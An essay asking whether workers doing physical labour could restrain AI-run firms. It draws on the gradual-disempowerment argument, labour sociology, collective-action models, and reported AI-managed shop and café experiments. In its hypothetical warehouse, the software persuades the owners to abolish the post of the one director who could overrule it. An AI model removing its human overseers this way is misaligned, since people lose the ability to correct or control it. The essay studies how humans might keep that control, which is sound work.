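# Physical labour as a check on AI-run institutions: whether workers would notice a loss of control and act together

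## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to run firms and public bodies while people still do the physical work. In such a firm, software would set prices, hire staff and choose suppliers, while people would stack shelves, drive lorries and mend pipes. An *AI-run institution* is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whoever formally owns or heads it. Its manual workers hold *physical leverage* over it, meaning that it cannot function without them and they could therefore restrain it by refusing to work.

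Some writers doubt that this leverage would achieve much by itself. Workers would have to notice that control was passing from people to machines, which might happen slowly and without any alarming event, and then act together. These writers draw on two recent arguments, one about how a society could gradually lose control and one about what makes a group of people powerful.

### Gradual disempowerment

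*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose control to AI without any system seizing it. Most other accounts describe a sudden event, in which a system outwits its makers or many systems turn on them at once. In the paper's account, firms, governments and private people gradually hand over more work and decisions because AI does them better or more cheaply, and those who hold back fall behind. Human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks until people can no longer recover it.

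The argument starts from the question of why large institutions serve people at all, even imperfectly. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to whole economies and states as well as to software. They see two sources of it. *Explicit* alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. *Implicit* alignment comes from dependence. An institution that needs people's labour and thought has to keep those people alive, trained and more or less willing, even if nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more and is hard to see because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

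The economic part of the argument starts from two stable ratios. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so production tends to follow their wants. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas are paid enough to supply it, and the customer can pay because he or she also has useful work to sell. If AI does the useful work, then by default the money stops flowing to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

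The argument about the state is similar, but has more history to draw on. Governments have needed taxes, soldiers and an educated workforce, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, hold that this need pushed them towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. "Rentier states", which live on oil revenue more than on taxes, can be less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. These states are the closest thing the argument has to a control group, but the comparison is poor because oil states differ from other states in much besides their revenue.

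The paper says little about strikes. It argues that unions lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives to human labour, which is surely right where those alternatives exist. But a warehouse may have software that plans every shift and still have no machine that can unload a mixed pallet. The question of physical leverage is about the period when AI has taken over management and much of the office work, but institutions still need people for physical labour. People's influence through other channels may already have weakened by then, and that need is a large part of what still ties the institutions to human interests.

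In the paper's simplified model of automation, which builds on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. If that is roughly right, workers would be in their strongest position while their pay was rising, and would have a pressing grievance only when that position was already weakening.

### "Wouldn't humans notice?"

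Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection that people would see what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", arguing that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others.

Voters who see firms replacing workers may turn to the state for help, but the firms that gained most from replacement will have more money to lobby and shape public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the state still steps in, taxes the profits of AI and pays citizens an income, it no longer depends on what citizens produce, which weakens the old bargain between taxation and representation. The authors call this shifting the burden, because a fix for the economy leaves people relying on a government that has fewer reasons to heed them. That government may also have AI tools for influencing what people believe and for predicting unrest, which would make coordination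 harder still. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, as each firm, ministry and household follows its own incentives. The paper gives a parallel account of how humans could lose control of culture.

This answer to the objection explains well enough why people who *had* noticed might fail to stop the process, but it explains much less about why they would fail to notice. The paper suggests two reasons. In what it calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of economic influence falls, and the prosperity may hide the shift. The harms may also be hard to picture in advance. Both suggestions are plausible, but the paper tests neither. Its argument therefore relies on an assumption about *recognition*, meaning workers' understanding that control is passing from people to AI-run institutions (as distinct from a grievance about pay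 or jobs).

The spillover argument also applies less strongly to physical workers than to voters or consumers. Lobbying and advertising can change laws and opinions, but they can't do physical work such as unloading a lorry. Money and political influence can still be used against workers, for example to restrict striking or hire replacements, but these obstacles are familiar and unions have sometimes overcome them.

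### Borretti's formula

In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti argues that the powerful still need other people. Factory workers can strike and halt production, truck drivers can halt the economy, the police can let a protest go ahead, and soldiers can mutiny, so ordinary people hold a sort of veto over the political order. He argues that they would lose this veto if AI did all of that work.

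Borretti thinks this check would disappear even if nobody lost a livelihood. The economist Alex Imas expects automation to move employment into a "relational sector", where the human touch is part of what the customer pays for. Borretti replies that nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike, or every personal chef or craft brewer. His reply works for those trades, but the passage he quotes from Imas also lists nurses and childcare workers. Some jobs in which people want a human being, such as nursing, are also jobs that a society cannot do without for a week.

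From there Borretti tries to say what power consists of. His first attempt is violence plus coordination, the recipe of a warrior class. It fails for voters in modern democracies, who have a say in the political order without threatening anyone. What they have in place of weapons, he suggests, is their work. That gives the formula

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

or in words: a group has power if, and only if, it can fight or can withhold work that matters, and can also coordinate to use that ability.

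Borretti's argument rests on three cases. Medieval peasants grew all the food, which gave them plenty of material leverage, but they were too poor, dispersed and illiterate to coordinate and use it. Soviet citizens were literate and had fairly modern communications, yet they did not turn their economic weight into political rights. Borretti's explanation is that surveillance and censorship of every channel broke their ability to coordinate. He rejects the simpler explanation, that the state would have killed them, because it would imply that no dictatorship could ever have liberalised. His positive example is France, where services make up about 80% of the economy but workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country by striking. He says every office worker there free-rides on the truck drivers and dockers.

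Put an AI-run institution with human manual workers into the formula. The workers are unarmed, so Violence is false. The institution needs their hands, so Work is true. The bracket comes out true whatever else happens, and what remains is

Power ⇔ Coordination

In its simplest form, the sceptical position about physical leverage is that even if AI-run institutions need human workers, those workers' leverage depends entirely on whether they can act together.

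The formula oversimplifies by treating work as either needed or not needed, when a strike's effect on an employer can range from a brief disruption to bankruptcy. It has no term for force used against strikers, so it can account for repression only as something that disrupts coordination. Strikers who coordinated perfectly and were then defeated by an army would count as a counterexample. The formula also has no term for whether workers recognise a loss of control. Workers who coordinate very well might use that ability to win longer breaks, without noticing that control had been lost.

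Borretti worries that if people's power rests on material work, countries should have become more authoritarian as employment moved into services, but they became less so. He answers that the material part of an economy stays vital however few people work in it, which the French case is meant to illustrate. But he does not much like this answer, because it is hard to falsify. If it is true, democracies could look healthy until AI replaces the last workers who matter, and only then collapse.

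The worry is fair, and it applies more widely than he suggests. In the peasant and Soviet cases, the main evidence that people could not coordinate is that they had no power. If an observer infers coordination from the outcome, no outcome can count against the formula. Researchers could instead measure coordination separately, through union membership, strike records, open or closed channels of communication and what people know about one another's views. They could then check whether workers with equal leverage but different levels of coordination fare differently. The claim about what happens after full automation can't be tested yet, but the claim that leverage is useless without coordination can be, because workers with leverage have long tried to coordinate, with and without success.

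### Position and organisation

Sociologists of labour had already drawn much the same distinction. Erik Olin Wright, in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), separated structural power, which workers have from their position in the economic system, from associational power, which they gain by forming collective organisations such as unions and parties. Beverly Silver, in *Forces of Labor* (2003), divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low or they have other ways to make a living. Workplace bargaining power comes from holding a position in production where a stoppage would spread.

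Silver's contrast between industries shows why it helps to separate position from organisation. Car workers on an assembly line could stop a whole company by stopping one plant, so a fairly small group could win a great deal. Textile workers had no such choke point and needed strong organisation to make up for it. A better-placed group thus has to bring together fewer people, so position and organisation can partly substitute for each other, which Borretti's strict "and" does not allow.

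Physical leverage is mostly workplace power. A cleaner who is essential tonight but easy to replace by Monday has leverage only until then. An AI-run institution may depend on human labour without depending on its current workers, and a particular workforce has leverage only if the institution needs those workers specifically. This distinction would disappear if all the available workers refused together, but getting them to do so depends on associational power.

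### A shop and a café

Two small businesses now use this arrangement. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents (AI models with tools that let them act on their own), opened both in 2026 and put an agent in charge of each.

The shop is Andon Market in San Francisco, and its agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, and it runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. People do the physical work. Attendants greet customers and restock shelves, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes, and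 before the opening Luna found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone and paid them afterwards. The trade news site blooloop quotes the company's explanation that Luna has no body and general-purpose robotics "isn’t quite there yet".

An AI agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed the café in Stockholm since mid-April. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also messages the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden. The baristas make and serve the coffee, and they also deal with Mona's mistakes. When Mona misses a bakery's deadline, they take sandwiches off the menu. According to a company post quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although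 the café has no stove, and then proposed cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas now keep a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see Mona's odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins.

Andon Labs, not either agent, is the legal employer at both sites, and workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company has said of the shop that "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, adds that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. A barista who went on strike would be in dispute with a company that has human founders, under ordinary employment law.

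The shop's first dismissal depended on human intervention. One worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop and the café are therefore AI-run in their daily operations, but workers can still appeal to a person when something serious comes up. The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns institutions where that person has gone or has stopped paying attention.

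The shop needs humans to restock its shelves, but its workers can also depend on its AI, Luna, to make sales. The Next Web reports that two staff members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something there in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, card or an app payment because nobody had authorised it.

Workers can be essential to an operation without having much leverage over whoever funds it. A walkout would close either the shop or the café by the next morning, but it is less clear that closing would hurt the owner. The shop has yet to make a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. An owner who loses money by opening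 can sit out a strike for some time, although Andon Labs would lose its experiment, which is presumably what it is paying for.

It is harder to establish how the staff see their position. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers at the shop described being managed by an AI as "nauseating and disgusting", whereas Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, writes of satisfied employees. Luna hired only two full-time workers at the start, so one person's mood could account for either report. The most telling remark comes from a Stockholm barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, who told Brooks that the workers were "pretty much safe" and that middle managers were the ones who should worry. He is right about who can be automated first, but his remark is about jobs. The fact that software has replaced the boss and cannot replace the barista could equally have led him to consider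 who is in charge and who could stop them.

### The chain of conditions

For physical leverage to work as a deliberate check on AI-run institutions, a number of things have to be true together.

1. *The work is indispensable.* The institution needs human hands, cannot quickly find other hands or a robot, and loses something it values when the work stops.
2. *Workers recognise the loss.* They understand that control is passing to AI-run institutions. Finding the manager incompetent, as the baristas with their shelf of napkins do, falls short of this.
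3. *They know that others recognise it too.* A worker who privately sees the problem may stay put for fear of walking out alone. The full version of this condition is *common knowledge*: everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on.
4. *They can organise.* They have some means of reaching one another, agreeing on a plan and holding to it, and enough associational power to get past the *collective action problem*, in which all would gain if enough people acted but each does better by leaving the cost to others.
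5. *They see a common interest.* A docker whose job is secure for ten years has to regard the trouble of a clerk who lost a job last year as the docker's own.
6. *They still want control.* People who have come to prefer that AI systems decide have no reason to strike over it.
7. *They make demands over control.* A strike that ends in higher pay and leaves every decision where it was has used the leverage on something else. A *demand over control* is about who decides, for example a veto over the introduction of robots.
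8. *They act in time.* Robots erode the leverage as they improve. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, guesses that full replacement is about two years off for a company like Walmart and five for health care. He has an interest in the answer, but his guess suggests how short the period might be.

An argument that needs many conditions to hold can easily fail even when each one is likely. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all eight would hold about 43% of the time. At 70% each, the figure drops to about 6%. But some conditions make others more likely. A union that can organise a strike also tells its members what their colleagues think, and a dispute over one robot can teach people what is at stake in the next. Anyone who estimates the eight chances separately and multiplies them will therefore tend to get too low a figure.

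The check may also not need all eight conditions. Borretti's "only if" makes coordination essential, but implicit alignment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, needs little beyond the first condition. An institution that cannot do without people has to look after them even if they haven't noticed anything, spoken to one another or asked for anything.

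## Does physical labour restrain an institution even if nobody coordinates?

Workers can restrain an employer without recognising a loss of control or acting together. People who have never discussed anything with a colleague still leave for better jobs, hold out for more money when labour is scarce, work slowly, ignore orders that make no sense and refuse tasks that look dangerous. All of this hurts the employer in some way, so few employers can treat their workers however they like. Recognition and coordination may still be necessary to restrain an institution in the ways that matter most here.

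### Quitting

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). They can leave without meeting or sharing an opinion. Hirschman's example is the settlers who left Europe for America. They wanted better lives for themselves, and any effect on the societies they left was unintended.

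How much quitting restrains an employer depends on how many workers leave when pay or conditions get worse. Real workers move less readily than those in the simplest textbook market, where everyone would leave a firm that paid slightly less than its rivals. In Big Think's example, one shop worker stays at Target for about 15 months, and another stays at Walmart, which pays less, for about 14. If an employer can underpay without losing its whole workforce, economists call this wage-setting power, or monopsony power.

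Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, estimated this power at a large American company with more than forty warehouses. The company introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour. Half the warehouses already paid more than that, and the others had to raise pay by 50 cents to $2, so the researchers could compare sites by the size of the rise. An extra dollar an hour (5.5%) halved the rate at which workers left. It also cut absence by 18.6% and raised boxes moved per worker-hour by 5.7%. The policy began during the pandemic, which might have distorted the results, but an earlier $2 rise at one warehouse had similar effects.

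From the departures, Emanuel and Harrington estimate a labour-supply elasticity of about nine, meaning that 1% more pay would attract or keep roughly 9% more workers. Their model turns this figure into a limit on underpayment. Let S be that elasticity, and let P be the percentage by which output per worker rises when pay rises by 1%. As long as P is no greater than one, the most profitable wage is

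wage = (S + P) / (S + 1) × the revenue an extra worker brings in

Emanuel and Harrington found that P was about one. At a value of one, the firm does best by paying the full amount that an extra worker brings in, so it gains nothing by underpaying. If pay had no effect on output, P would be zero, and the firm would do best by paying nine-tenths of that amount. The effect of pay on output can restrain the firm without a union or a strike, but the researchers point out that managers must believe in this effect and keep it in mind.

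### The five-dollar day

The Ford Motor Company shows the effect workers can have by leaving in large numbers, even without coordinating. According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, workers disliked the new assembly line so much that annual turnover had reached 380% by late 1913. The company had to hire about 50,000 men in a year to keep a workforce of under 14,000. Company surveys counted more than 7,300 departures in March 1913 alone, and about 71% of those men had failed to turn up for five days without an excuse.

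In January 1914 Ford raised pay from $2.34 for a nine-hour day to $5 for an eight-hour day. Raff and Summers, in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, attribute the decision to labour problems of this kind, and they report that long queues formed for Ford jobs and that productivity and profits rose. If they are right, Ford more than doubled the daily wage because thousands of workers had each decided separately to quit.

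Raff, who helped propose this explanation, later disputed it. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he found it implausible that Ford had raised pay in order to raise output. EBSCO's account adds another motive, that Ford dreaded union organisers and knew unhappy workers would be receptive to them. To the extent that this fear drove the decision, the five-dollar day is weaker evidence for uncoordinated pressure, because Ford was partly paying to prevent coordination.

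The workers gained no authority over the line. According to The Henry Ford museum, high pay made many of them willing to submit to its "relentless discipline". Half of the five dollars counted as "profits", and according to SUNY Press' *The Five Dollar Day*, a worker received that half only if he met the company's standards of efficiency and home life, which extended Ford's authority into workers' homes. Less than three weeks after the announcement, the wife of an assembly-line worker wrote to Henry Ford asking him to look into conditions on the line. Her letter was an example of what Hirschman calls voice, and it concerned conditions that the pay rise had not changed.

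### Working slowly and ignoring orders

Workers who stay can hold back effort. In *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), the political scientist James Scott studied how peasants resist through foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, false compliance and desertion. One of his cases is an Islamic tithe on rice in Malaysia, which the provincial authorities took over from the villages after 1960. Some farmers never registered their land. Others under-reported the harvest or handed over spoiled grain mixed with straw and stones. In Scott's sample, the authorities received less than a fifth of what the law required. The farmers held no demonstrations and sent no petitions, so the authorities had no leaders to arrest or buy off.

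Scott cites the historian Marc Bloch, who thought that the patient, silent struggles of French villages achieved more than their great uprisings, which almost always ended in massacre. On this view, medieval peasants used their leverage in ways that left few records, though Borretti says they could not use it.

A defender of Borretti's formula could answer that the peasants did coordinate. Scott holds that most everyday resistance depends on tacit cooperation. A poacher needs neighbours who won't inform on him, and the Malaysian farmers knew that everyone else was cheating too. But if shared silence counts as coordination, almost any workforce can coordinate, and the formula no longer gives much reason to worry that physical leverage will go unused.

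Quiet resistance can also achieve more than a lighter tax. Scott reports an estimate that as many as 250,000 white Southerners deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War. Nobody organised them, and he regards their refusal as decisive in some of the Confederacy's defeats. In China, peasants hid land and grain from the state for nearly two decades after the famine of the Great Leap Forward so that they could eat, often with the help of local officials. Many of the reforms of 1978, which broke up the collectives and returned responsibility for farming to families, legalised what villagers were already doing and gave them more control over their own work.

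The Chinese case suggests that scattered pressure can win more than material concessions. But when Soviet peasants brought Stalin's government to a similar impasse in 1929–30 by hiding and destroying their produce, Stalin responded with full collectivisation. The deportations, executions and famine that followed killed ten million people, by a conservative estimate that Scott gives. Soviet farmers could keep the collective farms unproductive for decades afterwards, but in Scott's judgement this non-cooperation could not by itself force a less exploitative system. He was also cautious about milder cases, writing in *Weapons of the Weak*, in a passage that Cochrane quotes, that these methods were unlikely to do more than "marginally affect" exploitation. Even the Malaysian farmers owed their success partly to the ruling party's wish to keep their votes.

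An AI-run institution would probably be harder to deceive than a tithe collector. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a review of Scott's work, lists among his central points that dominant classes often do not know what goes on beneath them. Software that reads every scanner and camera would detect more, but some work is hard to measure. In the warehouses Emanuel and Harrington studied, the company did not systematically track individual output, partly because a worker could retrieve boxes quickly while knocking others out of place, which slowed down colleagues.

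Workers who resist by ignoring a bad order often help their employer. The Stockholm baristas' warning about the eggs, for example, saved the café from a mess. When staff quietly discard an institution's worst instructions, they correct its errors, and it can go on giving instructions for longer than it otherwise could.

### Concessions made in advance

People with power often adjust their decisions beforehand to avoid trouble, so those who could cause the trouble never have to. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. This kind of influence is easy to miss. Friedrich's example was a senior official at the British Foreign Office who could recall only one occasion on which public opinion had forced a change of policy. Friedrich replied that officials had been asking themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react.

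An employer that has never faced a strike may have spent years making concessions to prevent one, or its workers may have been powerless. The two cases look alike from outside. Friedrich proposed looking for at least one decision that the employer had reversed under pressure, and treating it as a sign of wider influence.

What an institution concedes depends on the trouble it expects. If it expects workers to resign one at a time, it will offer whatever prevents that. Ford had reason to fear collective action, because unions existed elsewhere. The possibility of coordination can thus benefit workers even if they never coordinate, but the benefit should fade if the institution learns that they won't. Friedrich made a similar qualification about resistance to governments in *Man and His Government* (1963). He thought that passive resistance was likely to weaken any political order when it was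 "organized and continuous", which is close to the sceptics' position.

He also argued that many small revolutions prevent a big one, because they relieve tensions that might otherwise build up. Fixing problems early makes an employer better to work for, and it also makes workers less likely to challenge the employer's authority.

### A warehouse that meets every complaint

Suppose software runs a warehouse where people move the boxes. It sets pay, shifts and routes, and it predicts well which workers are likely to leave. Pay starts at $18.20 an hour, and each worker moves 100 boxes an hour.

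Workers begin leaving for a rival, and the software raises pay by a dollar. If they respond as Emanuel and Harrington's workers did, half as many leave, and each moves about 105.7 boxes an hour, which keeps the labour cost per box at 18.2 cents. Several workers separately refuse to enter a loading bay where a rack is leaning, and the software has the rack replaced. Workers ignore a new stacking rule because it wastes time, and the software withdraws it. In all three cases, the workers who complained get what they wanted.

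In the same year the software stops deliveries to small rural pharmacies because those routes lose money, and puts the savings into sorting robots. It persuades the owners to abolish the post of the one director who could overrule it. These decisions affect how the warehouse treats outsiders, what it is for and who is in charge, and nobody has resigned over any of them.

Refusals add up without any plan when each worker has a good reason to refuse no matter what the others do. Anyone sent to stand under the leaning rack has such a reason, and so does anyone facing low pay or hours that leave no time to sleep. But a worker who resigns over the pharmacies gives up a wage, changes nothing alone, and makes room for someone who minds less.

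The elasticity gives a rough estimate of what such a resignation costs the employer. If 5% of the people who would otherwise work at the warehouse refused because of the pharmacies, an elasticity of nine implies that it could fill the gap by raising pay about 0.6%, or 11 cents an hour. Even if half refused, a raise of 8%, or about $1.54 an hour, would be enough. Because workers respond so strongly to pay, an employer that underpays loses many of them, but it can also replace objectors with a small raise.

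This calculation assumes that there are other workers to hire. The company Emanuel and Harrington studied employed only 2% of the warehouse workers in its metropolitan areas, so it could draw on a large pool. If every warehouse in a region ran on similar software and people objected to all of them, a small pay rise at one site would mostly attract workers from the others, and ignoring the objection could cost employers far more. Uncoordinated refusal becomes more powerful as more people share the objection, but the workers still have to object to something beyond their own treatment.

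Exit may also remove the people most likely to object. Hirschman observed that voice weakens when an organisation's most valuable members leave. He added that promoting a talented few can make the domination of everyone else more secure than rigid separation would. Both could happen at the warehouse without anyone intending it, if the angriest workers resigned and the most persuasive ones became shift leaders.

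The example is simpler than a real workplace, where some complaints are hard to meet without giving up authority. A worker who has lost a week's pay to a software error may want a person to hear the appeal, and that person would need the power to overrule the software. If enough workers left over this, the warehouse might have to restore some human control, though it would probably try a better complaints system first.

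### Checks by accident

Workers strike over breaks, injuries and pay whether or not they have any view about AI. If those strikes kept interrupting AI-run institutions, they might limit the institutions' power by accident, even if nobody noticed the loss of control.

History offers some evidence that an institution that needs people can collapse because they leave, whatever their reasons. The deserters from the Confederate army were mostly poor farmers with families to feed. Scott notes that few of the Russian soldiers who deserted in the summer of 1917, or of the peasants who seized land, intended a revolution, though they helped to bring one about.

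Workers' grievances work as an accidental check only if they arise where control is being lost, and the warehouse example shows that they may not. An AI-run institution would provoke strikes at about the right time if it became a harsher employer as it gained power, but not if it became more generous. Kulveit and colleagues describe the more generous case as relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer as their influence shrinks.

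Strikers who do not say who should decide also let the employer choose the cheapest way to end the dispute. Drivers who stop work because software has cut their rest breaks might accept longer breaks, a bonus or a human dispatcher with the power to change the schedule. Only the dispatcher would return any control to people, and the drivers have no particular reason to insist on one.

Frequent stoppages might still slow an institution's expansion and give people more time to see what was happening. They would also make human labour less reliable, which would give the institution a reason to buy robots. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how soon robots could do the work. A walkout over breaks would be a serious obstacle for an institution ten years away from replacing its drivers, but an institution one year away might just order the machines early.

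East Germany in 1989 is the closest example of an accidental check, although the regime's fall also depended on coordinated protest. Hirschman had usually treated exit and voice as alternatives, but his later essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how they combined, as large-scale flight to West Germany and growing demonstrations in the major cities together brought down the regime. Families could leave separately, each for its own reasons, but a demonstration needed thousands of people to gather at the same place and time.

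## What turns private awareness into a joint refusal to work?

The workers in the software-run warehouse might all object privately to the abolition of the director's post. If they stopped work together for a week, they could probably get the post back. But each has to guess what the others will do, and the others are guessing too. Social scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s, usually with strikes, riots or revolutions in mind, and have found several reasons why people who want the same thing may fail to act for it.

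### Free riders

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known reason why workers with a shared grievance may not strike in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the director returns, everybody in the warehouse benefits, including those who kept working. Suppose the warehouse employs 1,000 people, the director's return is worth $2,000 to each, and a week on strike costs each striker $750 in pay. The workforce would gain a lot from a successful strike. But one extra striker might raise the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, so joining is worth $2 to that worker and costs $750. A purely self-interested worker would keep working and hope the others went on strike.

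Olson thought large groups could act together, but only if members had a selective incentive in addition to the common benefit, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person takes part. Unions have offered strike pay, insurance and help with grievances, and where the law allowed it they have required membership for the job. Olson noted that American workers who rarely attended union meetings voted overwhelmingly for compulsory membership. He saw no contradiction in this, since people who want an army may also want a law that makes everyone pay for it. Small groups can act together more easily because each member's contribution matters more and the others notice who is missing. A large union can gain some of this advantage by dividing into small branches.

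Free riding is more tempting in a strike over control than in a strike over pay. A pay rise goes mostly to the workforce that struck for it, but a director who can overrule the software also helps the rural pharmacies, their customers and perhaps people at other firms, none of whom lose a day's wages.

Olson's argument, taken literally, predicts fewer strikes than occur. The sociologists Fireman and Gamson (1977) gave more weight to solidarity, loyalty and a sense of urgency. Workers who feel they owe it to their colleagues to walk out do not compare $2 with $750. They are less likely to feel urgency when control is lost gradually, because no particular day stands out as the day to strike.

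### Why employers organise more easily

In "Two Logics of Collective Action", the German sociologists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal objected that theories like Olson's treated workers and employers as the same kind of group. A firm has already brought its machines, buildings and money under one management before any dispute begins. Workers cannot merge like that. They have separate households and worries, and a union has to get them to act together anyway. Jacobin's *Why the Deck Is Stacked Against Workers Under Capitalism* (2025) ranks the essay as Offe's most significant contribution.

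Employers can also measure most of what they want in money. Workers want safety, free evenings and a job next year as well as pay, and they have to argue among themselves about how much of one to give up for another. A larger union can do an employer more harm, but its members disagree about more things, especially if different groups of workers have conflicting interests. A union also needs its members to walk out, whereas an employers' association mainly needs its members to pay their dues. Offe and Wiesenthal thought that workers could make up for these disadvantages only by coming to see themselves as a group, so that they no longer judged a strike purely by what each of them would lose.

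The ease with which employers combine can be overstated, because firms compete, and one that settles early can take customers from rivals that are still holding out. Bowman's *Achieving Capitalist Solidarity* traces the belief that employers combine easily back to Adam Smith and Friedrich Engels, and adds that even Olson rated the chances of business groups fairly highly.

An AI-run institution might have a bigger advantage over strikers than an ordinary firm does. In an ordinary firm, some supervisors sympathise with the strikers, and managers quarrel over whether to settle. If software made most of the decisions, fewer people would be in a position to do either. If several firms used the same model, they might respond to strikes in the same way without employers meeting to coordinate.

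### One worker's threshold

Workers also differ in how many others must act before they join in. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or share a person's threshold, and listed strikes among the applications of the idea. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it, because being one of only a few strikers is risky, especially for people who are easy to dismiss.

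"Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" by Mark Granovetter uses a crowd on the edge of a riot as its main example, but the model applies equally well to 100 workers deciding whether to walk out. Each worker's threshold is the number of others who must walk out before that worker will. One worker has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The worker with threshold 0 walks out whatever the others do. That is enough for the worker with threshold 1 to follow, and the two of them are enough for the worker with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have walked out.

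Replacing the worker whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. The first worker still walks out, but nobody is willing to follow just one person, so the strike ends with a single striker.

The general rule is short. Let r be the share of workers who are out at a given moment, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. At the next moment the share on strike is

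r(next) = F(r(now))

and the numbers settle where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12.2, the strike stalls at about six people. At 12.3 practically everyone joins. No survey of staff opinion could tell those two workforces apart.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what a group's members wanted from what the group did. A workforce that has never resisted its AI managers may be content, or it may lack one person who would join after a single coworker refused to work.

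Real workers behave less predictably than those in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. If a worker with a threshold of 2 sometimes walks out after seeing only one colleague leave, the strike can get past the gap. Unions can also lower a nervous worker's threshold by offering strike pay or promising legal help. An employer can create a gap by dismissing the one worker who would have walked out first.

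### What workers hide from one another

In Granovetter's model, workers can see who has already left. Before a strike nobody has left, so workers have to rely on what colleagues tell them, and colleagues may not be candid. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for when people express a view they do not hold because they fear the consequences of stating their real one. Every objector who keeps quiet makes the next one feel more isolated. If an event then prompts a few to speak, it becomes safer for others to do so, and opposition can spread quickly where nobody had seen any.

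Kuran and others used this kind of reasoning to explain the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. According to *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011), they wanted to understand how a regime could collapse with no apparent change in economic or political conditions. The explanation fits 1989 well, but it is easy to apply in hindsight to any surprising revolt, because the revolt itself is often the evidence that people had hidden their opinions.

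Researchers can measure hidden opinions beforehand. For *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked 790 students in Hong Kong directly about sensitive political views. They gave another 786 a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. When asked directly, 21.6% of students supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights. The estimate from the list experiment was about 17 percentage points higher. For independence from China, which 46.5% supported openly, the two methods gave no significant difference. The students hid their support for violence but spoke freely about independence, which outsiders might have expected them to hide as well.

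Workers with doubts about an AI-run institution might discuss them openly all day rather than hide them. They might also exaggerate their doubts if colleagues expect complaints about the software, and an organiser who believed them would then call a strike that few people really wanted.

### Knowing what the others know

Even honest conversation may not be enough to make workers strike together. The game theorist Michael Chwe showed why in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), using an example of four people, here workers. Each is willing to strike if at least three of the four do. Each knows whether a colleague is willing only if the two of them talk, but all four know who talks to whom.

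In the first arrangement, a ring, Ana and Cal each talk to Ben and Dee but not to each other. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dee are willing, but she knows nothing about Cal. If Cal were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing workers and would stay at work. Ana therefore can't count on Ben or, for the same reason, on Dee. The other three are in the same position, so nobody strikes, although all four are willing and each knows of enough willing people.

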